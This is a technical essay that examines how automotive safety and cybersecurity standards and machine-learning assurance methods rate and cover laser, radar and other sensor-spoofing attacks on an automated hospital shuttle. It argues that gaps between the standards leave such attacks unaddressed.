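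The last step combines feasibility with impact. In the standard's example table, a severe impact gives a risk of 2, 3, 4 or 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) also gives a value of 3 for a severe impact with low feasibility.

| Method | Assumption | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Physical | Very low | 2 |
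| Attack vector | Adjacent | Medium | 4 |
| CVSS | Physical | Very low | 2 |
| CVSS | Adjacent, complex | Low | 3 |
| CVSS | Adjacent, simple | Medium | 4 |
| Points | First attacker | Very low | 2 |
| Points | Follower who builds the device | Medium | 4 |
| Points | Follower with a finished device | High | 5 |

Breier and Hou report that companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or higher. By that rule, a maker that classifies the laser attack as physical could leave the shuttle unchanged, while one that classifies it as adjacent would have to add protection. A type-approval authority could still challenge either maker's reasoning.

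### Whether a distant attacker is "physical"

The obvious reasons to rate the attack "physical" are that laser light is a physical signal and that the attacker has to be near the shuttle, can be caught there and can attack only one vehicle at a time. Somebody who breaks into a manufacturer's server may reach thousands of vehicles from another country.

In CVSS version 3.1, a "physical" attack requires the attacker to touch or manipulate the component. Somebody with a laser 70 metres away does neither. Having to be nearby does not make an attack physical, since a Bluetooth attacker also has to be nearby and Bluetooth is a standard example of an adjacent attack. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe the attack-vector method as a measure of logical and physical distance, in which a more remote attacker gets a higher rating. It would therefore make little sense to give an attacker across the road the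 same rating as one who has opened the lidar's housing.

"Adjacent" is therefore the better choice, though it is an imperfect fit because CVSS defines it in terms of networks and a beam of light is not a network connection. Breier and Hou avoid the problem by leaving sensor spoofing out of their method and stating that it needs its own interpretation of feasibility. Their five types of attacker include a vehicle's owner, a workshop and a thief with brief access to the vehicle, but not someone who attacks from the roadside without touching it.

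The points method suits such an attacker better because it measures effort. Its main difficulty is rating the time an attack takes, since the first person to develop it may need months, while those who follow can use the published procedure. Breier and Hou recommend rating the follower, unless there is evidence that each new target requires the same work again. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives others time to copy an attack. Smart card certifiers already rate developing an attack separately from using it later, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction.

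For lidar spoofing, the follower's rating is more reasonable. Researchers have published the method and tested it on several commercial lidars, and an attacker can buy the lidar model the shuttle uses and practise at home. The equipment is still costly and hard to build, so a medium rating is easier to defend than a high one.

The maker might also argue that spoofing is irrelevant because simpler attacks exist. Breier and Hou give a precise test for this argument: the simpler attack has to cause all the same damage and be no harder in any of the five factors. Although they designed the test for attacks on electronics, it also works for sensors:

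- **A false wall.** Somebody could make the shuttle brake just as hard by stepping in front of it, with no equipment at all. The laser adds little to that risk.
- **A hidden pedestrian.** Covering the lidar with a bag would be simpler than using a laser, but the shuttle can detect a blocked lidar and stop. A flood of false pulses may leave it driving, so the simpler attack does not cause the same damage.

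### What published assessments concluded

The most extensive published ratings of sensor attacks are for cameras. Kühr and colleagues applied the standard's points method to attacks from the research literature. Of 15 attacks on the camera itself, they rated 5 as low risk, 4 as medium and 6 as high. The high-risk attacks include several that exploit the rolling shutter and one that uses infrared light. They also rated one method of blinding cameras with strong light as high risk because it needs only standard equipment and little expertise.

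Fourteen of the 15 attacks enter from the physical world, and one targets the camera's data connection. If an analyst classed those 14 as physical and used either of the other two methods, all 14 attacks would be rated very low in feasibility and at most 2 in risk.

Kühr and colleagues changed the method, however. They left out elapsed time, arguing that it distorts the rating of attacks that exploit hardware characteristics. Leaving it out makes attacks look easier, because adding 17 points for up to six months of preparation would turn a high feasibility rating into medium at best. They also replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which researchers had shown the attack to work. An attack from tens of metres away gets 0 points, and one that works only within 10 centimetres gets 10.

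Distance is a sensible measure for an attack through the air, and it explains much of their result, since all five low-risk attacks on the camera had a range of less than a metre. By the same rules, the roadside laser would get 6 points for expertise and 7 for equipment, for a total of 13, which is just inside the high band.

*Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems* (Pickford, Attale and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result for tyre-pressure sensors. An attacker up to about 40 metres away can send the vehicle false pressure readings by radio. This is a network attack, but the attacker is in a similar position to someone with a laser. Pickford and colleagues rated the attack's feasibility as very low, at 36 points, and its impact as moderate.

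More than half of those points, 19, are for elapsed time, and without them the total would be 17, or medium. Pickford and colleagues count the time since an attack's publication, reasoning that manufacturers have had longer to respond. Breier and Hou's rule for followers implies the opposite, because publication makes an attack easier to copy. An old attack becomes harder only if manufacturers have fixed the problem, and the years since publication are poor evidence that they have.

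Breier and Hou also worked through an example of their own, a computer that connects a vehicle's internal networks. The attack-vector and CVSS methods rated all seven physical attacks on it as very low, with risks of 1 or 2. One of these attacks used an open debugging port to read a secret shared by every vehicle of that type. A company using the usual risk threshold of 3 would have had no reason to close the port. The architecture is hypothetical, but researchers successfully carried out the ten published attacks that Breier and Hou reviewed, and the same two methods rate all ten as very low.

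Oberti and colleagues found a similar problem with engine computers, which owners often reprogram. An owner has unlimited time and access, so physical attacks are common, yet the standard's example values rate them as very unlikely to succeed. They propose adjusting the values according to how much people discuss each attack on Twitter. The result changed when they counted only recent posts. This method would also be of little use for lidar spoofing, which has no comparable market of paying customers.

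In a thorough analysis of a car whose automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras and lidar, Shimizu and colleagues found 102 sensor attack scenarios. Starting from five safety conditions, they identified 21 control actions that could violate them and 15 ways those actions could come about. They then matched these with 11 types of sensor attack to produce the scenarios, but did not rate how feasible they were.

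They also built a simulator to test the consequences, which could help a manufacturer justify its impact ratings. In one test, a car at 25 km/h approached a pedestrian while an attacker jammed its radar. With radar alone, the car detected the pedestrian too late to avoid a collision. When it also used the camera, it stopped in time. Requiring 9 detections out of 12 to confirm an object led to more crashes than requiring 2 out of 2, although the faster rule sometimes made the car brake too early.

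### Assurance levels and the next document

Classing an attack as physical can also make a company's security work less rigorous. Another annex of ISO/SAE 21434 describes cybersecurity assurance levels, from CAL1 to CAL4, which determine how rigorous that work should be. The annex's example derives the level from the impact and the attack vector. According to Breier and Hou, a physical attack gets CAL1 for a moderate or major impact and CAL2 for a severe one, the lowest level available in each case. A maker that classed lidar spoofing as physical would therefore give it a low risk rating and examine its defences less rigorously.

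Breier and Hou's analysis, from October 2026, still uses the first edition of the standard. They describe a companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, as under publication. The companion document develops the assurance levels further and introduces "targeted attack feasibility", the feasibility that should remain after the manufacturer adds its protections.

Such a target could be useful for sensors. The shuttle's maker could require its lidar supplier to reduce the feasibility of spoofing to "low or below" and to explain how its design does so. But if the two companies class the attack as physical and use the attack-vector or CVSS method, any lidar meets the target without any added protection.

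## Safety standards that assume no attacker

A lidar can miss a pedestrian without being attacked, because a part has broken or because fog scatters its light. Two road-vehicle safety standards cover such cases. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from the limits of a system that has not failed. Both leave deliberate attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. But a manufacturer that follows ISO/SAE 21434 may rate a laser attack as barely feasible and do nothing about it, in which case none of the three standards requires protection against that attack.

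### What ISO 26262 asks of sensor hardware

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) limits the standard to hazards "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related electrical and electronic systems. The scope does not mention attacks, and they fall outside it because a sensor can be attacked without malfunctioning.

The work starts with a hazard analysis, which Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes step by step. The manufacturer lists possible malfunctions, considers each in different driving situations and gives three ratings:

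- how often the vehicle is in that situation, from 0 to 4
- how severe the harm could be, from 0 to 3
- how hard it would be for the driver to avoid the harm, from 0 to 3.

The sum of the three ratings determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A at 7 points to D, the strictest, at 10. If the sum is below 7 or any rating is zero, no special safety requirements apply. On the hospital campus, people often cross in front of the shuttle (4), a collision could kill someone (3), and there is no driver to brake (3). The total is 10, or ASIL D.

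None of these ratings depends on why the shuttle fails to brake, so the resulting safety goal, to brake for a pedestrian, applies equally to laser attacks and broken parts. The standard does not consider attacks at the next stage, when the maker has to show that its hardware is reliable enough to meet the goal.

ISO 26262 treats hardware faults as random events with a measurable rate. The unit is the FIT (failures in time), which is one fault in a billion hours. According to Schildbach, the target is 10 FIT for ASIL D, or one failure in 100 million hours, and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. Diagnostic coverage, the share of faults that the system's own checks catch, helps to meet the target. Suppose dangerous faults occur in the lidar's receiver at a rate of 200 FIT, and the checks catch 99% of them:

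200 × (1 − 0.99) = 2 FIT

That leaves 8 FIT for the rest of the hardware. *Calculation of Failure Detection Probability on Safety Mechanisms of Correlated Sensor Signals* analyses one such check, which measures the same quantity along two signal paths and compares the results.

Design errors and software bugs do not occur at random. *SISSA* (2024) notes that ISO 26262 treats these "systematic" failures as hard to quantify. The standard therefore sets no failure rate for software and instead requires a more rigorous development process.

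A spoofed lidar fits neither category, because nothing in it has broken and it has no bug if it measures light as specified. ISO 26262 assumes that the specified function is safe, so it does not treat the specification itself as a design error, though a critic could.

The standard's cybersecurity requirements are mainly about communication. According to David Ward, an engineer at the vehicle-testing company HORIBA MIRA, companies need effective channels between their safety engineers and related disciplines, such as cybersecurity (Ward (2019), in the mailing-list discussion *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*). An informative annex to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018) suggests, but does not require, ways for the two disciplines to work together. A new edition could require more, but its publication is planned for the second quarter of 2028, according to the consultancy Omnex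 (2026).

### What SOTIF asks about sensor limits

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), looks more promising because it concerns sensors that work as designed. Its two main terms are "performance insufficiency", a technical limitation such as a sensor's limited range, and "triggering condition", a circumstance that turns the limitation into hazardous behaviour. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The standard also covers the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, the subject of the later ISO/PAS 8800.

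The manufacturer sorts driving scenarios by whether it knows about them and whether they are hazardous. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as shrinking the two hazardous groups. Once the manufacturer finds an unknown hazardous scenario, the scenario becomes known, and a design change can then make it safe. For example, test drives might show that low winter sun hides pedestrians from the shuttle's camera on one route. The manufacturer could then improve the camera or keep the shuttle off that route in the late afternoon.

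The maker also needs evidence about hazards it has not found. ISO suggests deriving an acceptable accident rate from traffic statistics and then running a long test without hazardous behaviour. A common statistical rule is that if no event occurs in T hours of testing, the true rate is below about 3/T with 95% confidence. A test of 300,000 hours would therefore support a claim of less than one event in 100,000 hours. This holds only if later driving resembles the test, so a test in which nobody attacked the shuttle provides no evidence about how it would respond to an attack.

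### The same error under different standards

Unlike ISO 26262, ISO 21448 explicitly excludes attacks. It does not apply to "cybersecurity threats" or to "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. It covers foreseeable misuse, but its definition of that term excludes use intended to cause harm.

A table in the standard's introduction assigns each cause of a hazard to one or more standards. For the shuttle's lidar, it would work roughly like this:

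| Why the lidar misses the pedestrian | Main standard |
|---|---|
| Its photodetector has failed | ISO 26262 |
| Fog scatters its light | ISO 21448 |
| Another vehicle's lidar interferes with it | ISO 21448 |
| Somebody floods it with laser pulses | ISO/SAE 21434, if this counts as exploiting a security vulnerability |

The condition in the last row is a weak point because engineers may read it differently. ISO assigns an "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434. A safety engineer may assume that this covers any laser attack, while a cybersecurity engineer who looks for vulnerabilities in software and networks finds none. The same table makes the safety standards responsible for effects from the vehicle's surroundings, including other road users and electromagnetic interference. A laser would also fit the definition of a triggering condition, which depends on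 the scenario regardless of motive, so only the exclusions in the scope rule it out.

Scene attacks fit more naturally under SOTIF. ISO's example of a triggering condition involves a misread road sign, and its table puts passive infrastructure, which would include signs, within ISO 21448. "Feature abuse" is a poor description of putting stickers on a sign, because the person doing it is not using the shuttle. It is also debatable whether a sticker is a cybersecurity threat. A manufacturer that considers dirty and damaged signs has little reason to ignore vandalised ones.

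ISO 21448 excludes attacks, and it is also not intended for existing functions with well-established test methods. ISO gives airbags and dynamic stability control as examples. Both rely on motion sensors, which can be disturbed by sound.

Research on sensor faults often leaves out attackers too. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) classify camera, lidar and radar faults by whether they originate in hardware, the environment, calibration, software or a combination of these. They relate the environmental faults to SOTIF and the hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262. No category covers deliberate attacks. They also released 94 software routines that imitate fault symptoms in recorded sensor data. A manufacturer could use some of these to test its vehicles' response to an attack with similar symptoms, but would have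 to decide how severe and how well timed the attack should be.

Schildbach considered security "largely orthogonal" to both kinds of safety and thought engineers could deal with it independently. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, criticise vehicle standards for not integrating safety and security. Treating them separately works reasonably well for something like an encrypted data link, but badly for sensor attacks, because the most useful defences, such as a different type of sensor or a safe stop, are safety measures. Safety engineers choose these measures, and their standards do not require them to consider a laser attack.

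### Two reliable sensors and one attacker

Suppose the shuttle's camera and lidar each have a probability of 10⁻⁴ of missing a particular pedestrian. If their failures are independent, the probability that both miss is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Even accidental failures are seldom fully independent. If 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the lidar miss, such as thick fog, the joint probability is about 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁸ if the failures were independent. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), Part 9 of ISO 26262, therefore requires an analysis of dependent failures. The vocabulary in Part 1 gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and reports a fault if they differ by 5 °C or more. This system does not detect a fault if both sensors are wrong by a similar amount.

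An attacker can produce this situation on purpose. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody attacks both of the shuttle's sensors as it approaches the pedestrian, and half of such attacks succeed. The joint probability becomes:

10⁻⁸ + 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ = 5.1 × 10⁻⁷

This is 51 times the original figure. Making each sensor ten times more reliable would cut the first term to 10⁻¹⁰ and leave the second unchanged. The one-in-a-million chance is an assumption, and data on random faults cannot replace it with a measurement.

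An attacker can also wait until the lidar has to detect a pedestrian, whereas a random failure is very unlikely to begin at that moment. At a failure rate of 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, the chance that a random failure begins during a particular three seconds is about 8 × 10⁻¹².

Adding a third sensor may not protect a system against an attack. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) analyses a steering system with three redundant sensors, any of which can drift while appearing to work. If two drift, they outvote the good one. Two sensors are unlikely to drift at the same time by chance, but an attacker could disturb three motion sensors of the same model by playing a single tone.

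ISO 26262 requires engineers to consider combinations of more than two failures when the safety concept relies on redundant safety mechanisms, according to a clause quoted in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019). These are still combinations of failures, with probabilities that come from random faults.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020), from a British and Japanese research project on automated vehicles, advises engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and to base estimates of how they correlate on experiments where possible. Few such experiments exist for sensor attacks, because researchers have tested most published attacks against one sensor at a time. Redundancy still makes the attacker's task harder, especially if the sensors work on different physical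 principles, but the figure of 10⁻⁸ does not measure how much harder.

### Treating an attack as a performance limit

Shimizu and colleagues propose including sensor attacks in the SOTIF process. Engineers already use SOTIF to examine what a vehicle does when a sensor reaches its limits, so they can also examine what it does when an attacker pushes the sensor to those limits. The shuttle's maker would add a flood of laser pulses to a list of conditions that already includes glare and fog, then check whether the shuttle still stops.

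The researchers chose STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) because it can find hazards in which no component has failed. It starts from unsafe commands, such as braking too late, and works back to their causes. They applied it to a car with automatic emergency braking, which led to the 102 attack scenarios mentioned earlier. Each scenario is only a short description, for example that jamming stops the radar from detecting a pedestrian. To simulate one, the researchers add it to an ordinary driving scenario and choose the attacker's position and signal strength. Their simulator supports 278 variations of the scenarios that Japanese and European consumer test programmes use for emergency braking.

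In the radar-jamming runs described earlier, a pedestrian stepped out from behind stationary vehicles while a jammer transmitted from a fixed point ahead. With the jammer 30 metres away and as powerful as the car's radar, the radar detected the pedestrian only at a distance close to zero, so the car could not have stopped in time without its camera.

The rule for confirming an object also mattered, probably because the car keeps moving while it waits for enough detections. If the sensors take 20 measurements a second, nine detections take at least 0.45 seconds, in which a car at 25 km/h travels 3.1 metres. Two detections take at least 0.1 seconds, in which it travels 0.7 metres. Waiting for more detections to filter out accidental errors can therefore use up the distance the car needs to stop during an attack.

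The results show that the method can guide a design, but they are weak evidence of safety. The researchers simulated everything, and they treat the finding that stronger or closer jammers cause more crashes as proof that the simulation is valid. An inaccurate simulator could easily produce the same trend. They also attacked only the radar in these runs, so the camera's success shows the value of a second sensor only when that sensor is not under attack. They did not test attacks on both sensors at once.

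Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a broader, "security-informed" hazard analysis that considers attacks alongside accidents. Engineers would review it periodically and whenever they learn of a new threat. Regular review matters more for attacks than for weather because attackers adapt to new defenses. For example, after manufacturers introduced pulse fingerprinting for lidar, researchers got past it by sending pulses faster. A scenario that the manufacturer had moved into the "known and safe" group can therefore become hazardous again.

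*SISSA*, a later paper, also combines safety and security by monitoring traffic on a running vehicle's internal Ethernet network for signs of both hardware failures and cyberattacks. This could reveal a forged message but might miss a spoofed lidar, which may send correctly formatted messages at the usual times with only the distances wrong.

### An attack has no natural frequency

A serious objection to treating attacks as triggering conditions is that their probability is hard to estimate, and ISO 21448 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The shuttle's maker can estimate from weather records how often fog covers the campus, but the frequency of attacks depends on people's motives and could rise suddenly if somebody published instructions or started selling a device. The maker therefore cannot count attacks towards an accident rate in the same way as fog.

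The objection applies only to the statistical part of SOTIF. ISO also allows qualitative acceptance criteria, such as reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". ISO 26262 already covers software errors without assigning them a failure rate, so the lack of a failure rate is a poor reason to leave a cause out of a safety standard.

The maker can also examine what happens if an attack occurs without estimating how often one will, as Shimizu and colleagues do. It is hard to decide how strong an attacker to assume, because enough power will defeat any sensor. Feasibility ratings from a TARA could help with that choice, but they are rankings, not probabilities, so they cannot be used to calculate accidents per hour.

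Another option is to work backwards and ask how rare attacks would have to be. Suppose the maker accepts 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour from this cause, and half of all attacks lead to a collision. The highest tolerable rate of attacks is:

10⁻⁸ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is one attack in 50 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would take about 17 years to accumulate that many hours. Few companies could justify predicting at most one attack on their fleet in that time. If better defences reduced the success rate of attacks to one in a thousand, the fleet could tolerate 30 attacks a year. The maker would then know how much its safety claim depended on the frequency of attacks, even though it still would not know the true frequency.

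### Safety cases for automated vehicles

UL 4600, a US standard released in April 2020, offers a way to make such an argument. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) explains that the standard lists the topics a manufacturer must address in its safety case, an assurance case about safety. It does not recommend particular technology or set pass/fail criteria.

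This format suits attacks better than a failure rate does. The shuttle's maker could claim that no single light source can blind both sensors, present tests as evidence and let an assessor challenge them. Whether UL 4600 requires this depends on how the list treats malicious causes, which is unclear from the summary by Radlak and colleagues. They name ISO/SAE 21434 as the standard for deliberate attacks. Even if the list included sensor attacks, the maker would choose the attack signal and the pass criterion, so UL 4600 could not provide the strongest form of coverage.

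ISO/TS 5083 concerns the design, verification and validation of safe automated driving systems. An earlier ISO project, TR 4804, was meant to cover both safety and cybersecurity, according to Radlak and colleagues. The title of ISO/TS 5083 mentions only safety, but the text might still consider malicious causes. BSI, the UK's national standards body, lists drafting work on the document from 12 February 2027. The drafters could state whether a safety case has to consider attacks that use light, sound or radio waves.

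## Where assurance of machine-learning perception draws its boundary

A manufacturer has to show that a learned perception model works well enough before relying on it, but engineers cannot check a neural network line by line as they would ordinary software. Newer documents therefore concentrate on the model's data, training and tests. The system boundary, which marks the limit of what they assess, is usually at the model's input. A false laser echo enters earlier, through the lidar, so it usually falls outside the assessment.

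The assurance boundary separates attacks on the scene from attacks on the sensors. If stickers on a road sign make the model misread it, the error falls inside the boundary, and the model's developers are responsible for it. If someone floods a hospital shuttle's lidar with laser pulses and a pedestrian is missing from the data as a result, a model that reports no pedestrian has arguably worked correctly.

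AMLAS, from the University of York, is a detailed method that is free to read. Its first version requires developers to consider false inputs, including deliberate ones, but only in the last of six stages. A 2025 account of the method omits deliberate false inputs. SACE, York's companion method for whole systems, gives engineers several ways to find a sensor attack but leaves it to them to consider an attacker.

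### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component, which it defines as a model and the computing platform it runs on. It focuses on models trained on labelled examples before the product enters service. The system's safety requirements come from outside the method, and the safety case explicitly assumes they are correct.

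AMLAS has no legal force. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *AMLAS Tool User Guide* referred to version 1.1 in May 2022. A later journal article, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), revised parts of the method. York still offers the guidance for download. According to the web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, new standards refer to the guidance.

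The stages of the 2021 version are:

| Stage | Main outputs | Where sensors enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | The system description should show how the component relates to the sensors |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness | Robustness includes coping with sensor failure |
| 3. Data | Separate data for development, internal tests and verification | The data should come from sensors in realistic positions |
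| 4. Learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | Sensor noise can mislead the model during training |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers have not seen | Tests can imitate defects, such as blur from dirt on a lens |
| 6. Deployment | A log of erroneous behaviour and integration test results | Developers connect the model to real sensors and consider false inputs |

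Each stage also produces part of the written argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence in all, none of which is a threat analysis.

The requirements in stage 2 leave some room to cover attacks. AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, defines robustness as performing well on inputs that are similar but not identical to the training data. Developers must state their assumptions, which could include how reliable the sensors' outputs are. They should count a security requirement as a safety requirement only if it affects how safe the model's output is. A requirement to protect against a laser that hides pedestrians meets that condition, so a developer who thought of the attack would have good reason to include it.

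The aim of stage 3 is to make the data match the finished product. For a vehicle, that means leaving out pictures from very high or low viewpoints. Paterson and colleagues accept data from a different camera if it has comparable performance and the same resolution. This is sensible for training but can hide a difference in security. The model might work equally well with two lidars of the same range and resolution, even if only one varied its pulse timing to hinder spoofing.

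During verification, an independent team deliberately looks for realistic conditions in which the model fails, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Paterson and colleagues call this an "adversarial mindset", by which they mean searching for difficult conditions, not interfering with the camera.

Deliberate interference appears only in stage 6 of the 2021 version. When developers integrate the model, they must consider erroneous inputs, which may come from noise, a complex environment or "adversarial behaviours". They record these inputs in a log. The safety case then has to show that the system monitors for them and responds acceptably, for example through redundancy or a restricted mode of operation.

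This comes close to requiring a countermeasure, the third of the four strengths of coverage. But the developers decide which false inputs to predict, and AMLAS doesn't list any specific sensor attacks. They must justify their choice in the safety case, so an assessor could at least ask why they left lasers out of the shuttle's log.

The 2025 account gives less basis for that question. Paterson and colleagues replace the log of erroneous behaviour with a log of deployment assumptions, such as the type of sensor, the computing hardware and the inputs the model is likely to receive, and they do not repeat the reference to adversarial behaviour. The shuttle's maker could record which lidar the vehicle should have and confirm that it is fitted, without ever considering whether somebody might spoof it.

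### The shuttle's argument in outline

Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a detector for stop signs. The detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1%, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They combine these requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 out of 1.

A similar argument for the shuttle's lidar might run as follows:

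1. The pedestrian detector is safe enough to support emergency braking on the campus.
2. To be safe enough, it has to find a pedestrian within 30 metres in at least 95% of lidar scans. The shuttle needs 7.7 metres to stop from 20 km/h, so a lidar that scans ten times a second makes about 40 scans before the shuttle has to brake.
3. The developers trained the model on scans from the same type of lidar, mounted at the same height, in the kinds of weather that the campus gets.
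4. The model meets the requirement on scans that its developers had never seen.
5. In service, the lidar gives the model similar scans, which show what is really in front of the shuttle. *This step rests on trustworthy lidar data.*
6. If the scans no longer fit that description, the shuttle detects the problem and slows down or stops.

AMLAS produces plenty of evidence for steps 3 and 4, but weaker evidence for step 5. The lidar can be the right model, mounted at the right height, and part of an assembled system that passed its tests, even while someone is flooding it with laser pulses.

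To support step 5 against an attacker, the maker would need either measurements of how this lidar behaves under attack or a good reason to think nobody could get into position to attack it. AMLAS does not specifically call for either. Such a reason would be hard to find, because the shuttle travels among the public on a fixed route.

The argument then depends on step 6. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the inputs statistically with the training data and using the model's confidence in its output. The comparison could work against a flood of pulses, which leaves a recognisable random pattern. It would be less useful against a few false points that an attacker had designed to resemble a real object.

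A neural network's confidence is a poor safeguard on its own. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) warn in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that networks can be wrong with high confidence, both in unfamiliar conditions and under attack. Better uncertainty estimates exist but can be slow. In one experiment they cite, the estimate required 128 runs of a steering model. If the model ran one after another at 5 milliseconds per run, the check would take 0.64 seconds, and the shuttle would travel 3.6 metres in that time at 20 km/h.

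### Robustness to weather and to an attacker

Assurance documents often require robustness, by which they usually mean robustness to natural changes. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list six features: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is. Each has three or four levels, giving 1,728 combinations, and the developers need data for every one that could occur. Damage to the sign resembles a scene attack, although ordinary dents and scratches are not designed to deceive a model. None of the six features describes an attack on the camera.

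A laser would be hard to add as a seventh feature because an attack has no natural limit. Developers can find out how dense fog gets on the campus. In an illustrative graph by Paterson and colleagues, the detector's score falls below 0.90 once simulated fog exceeds a level of 0.5. If fog on the campus never gets that dense, the detector meets its requirement. But an attacker can buy a stronger laser if a level of 0.5 is not enough.

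Averages can also conceal an attack. Suppose a pedestrian is within range of the shuttle for six minutes in an hour. At ten scans a second, that makes 3,600 scans, and the 95% requirement allows the detector to miss the pedestrian in 180 of them. An attack that hides the pedestrian for three seconds causes only 30 misses:

30 / 3,600 = 0.8%

The detector could therefore comfortably meet its requirement in the same hour that the shuttle hit someone. Natural causes such as low sun can also produce a run of misses, but an attacker can time the run for the three seconds in which it would cause a collision.

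Combining several frames does not solve this problem. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that compensates for a pedestrian detector's errors by taking the majority result from a series of frames. If the detector is right in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, the majority of five frames is right 94% of the time:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.94

A laser can cause the same error frame after frame. In the lidar tests on a moving car, one attack hid the pedestrian in every measurement at 50–70 metres. A majority vote across those measurements would have missed the pedestrian.

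Preparing for natural faults is still useful when an attack has similar effects. A vehicle that stops when its lidar fails will also stop when radio interference shuts the lidar down. A camera model that works in glare may also work when an attacker shines a weak lamp at the camera. But a maker would have to test this, since a model that handles missing lidar points may fail on a scan full of random ones.

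Formal verification comes closer to what security requires. It can prove, for example, that a model's output for a particular image stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. The proof covers every change within that limit, including any that an attacker designs. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a result provides little evidence of how the model performs in rain. It provides even less evidence of how the model performs when a laser replaces much of a scan with noise, because those changes are far larger. According to Paterson and colleagues, these methods also cannot yet handle networks as large as those used in many industrial applications.

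Researchers have studied robustness to attackers extensively, but safety engineers may regard it as somebody else's responsibility. Mohseni and colleagues at Texas A&M University and Nvidia classify deliberate exploitation of a model as a security concern, not a safety concern. ISO 21448 divides the work in much the same way. This division lets engineers claim in a safety case that a model is robust without giving any evidence about attacks.

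### Whether whole-system assurance covers the sensors

There are good reasons to keep sensors out of a model's safety case. The people who train a model may have no control over the lidar's design, and they may supply the same model for several vehicles. The best protection against a sensor attack is also often outside the model. AMLAS allows for this by letting developers set a less demanding requirement for the model if another component provides redundancy. Paterson and colleagues also state that developers need to combine AMLAS with guidance for the whole system, such as SACE and ISO 21448.

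A narrow boundary is therefore reasonable if the whole-system document addresses the assumptions in the model's safety case. ISO 21448 does not do this for laser attacks because it excludes attacks altogether, but SACE is more promising.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the development of an autonomous system from the first concept through subsystem requirements to verification. For components that use machine learning, it refers developers to AMLAS, which is also voluntary. Version 1.1 of SACE, published in July 2026, mainly revised the verification stage.

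Engineers could consider an attacker at the start of the analysis, when they describe where the system will operate and whom it will meet. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area and advise its makers to treat children and adults separately. They also ask engineers to consider people and things that have no part in the system's task. An attacker with a laser fits that description, but the engineers would have to think of including one.

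The engineers next compare the actual situation with the system's representation of it. In an example with an office robot, an object blocks the robot's path, the robot does not detect it, and the two collide. The engineers classify this as hazardous whatever caused the mistake, so the analysis already covers the consequences of hiding a pedestrian from the shuttle. But as with the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, they can identify the danger without considering an attack as its cause.

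The design stage is less helpful. Hawkins and colleagues divide an automated vehicle into smaller parts and assign safety requirements to each, but the division may stop at the camera, lidar and GPS receiver because the vehicle's developer buys these as finished units. The weaknesses that attackers exploit, such as those in the lidar's pulse timing and receiving circuit, are inside these units.

The vehicle's developer can still influence bought sensors through requirements. If a sensor cannot meet a requirement, the developer has to change the design. For example, the shuttle's maker could require a lidar that does not lose pedestrians under a stated amount of laser light. If no supplier could provide one, the maker would need to add a different sensor to compensate. This would deal with the attack effectively, but only if somebody wrote the requirement.

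Engineers are most likely to find the attack when they look for hazardous failures. They ask how each guideword on a list could apply to a component. Hawkins and colleagues define several guidewords for perception, and all of those in the table below could describe an attack as well as an accident. The causes listed are examples for the shuttle.

| Guideword | Accidental cause | Attack with a similar effect |
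|---|---|---|
| Less: the system detects too few objects | Fog hides a pedestrian | A flood of laser pulses hides a pedestrian |
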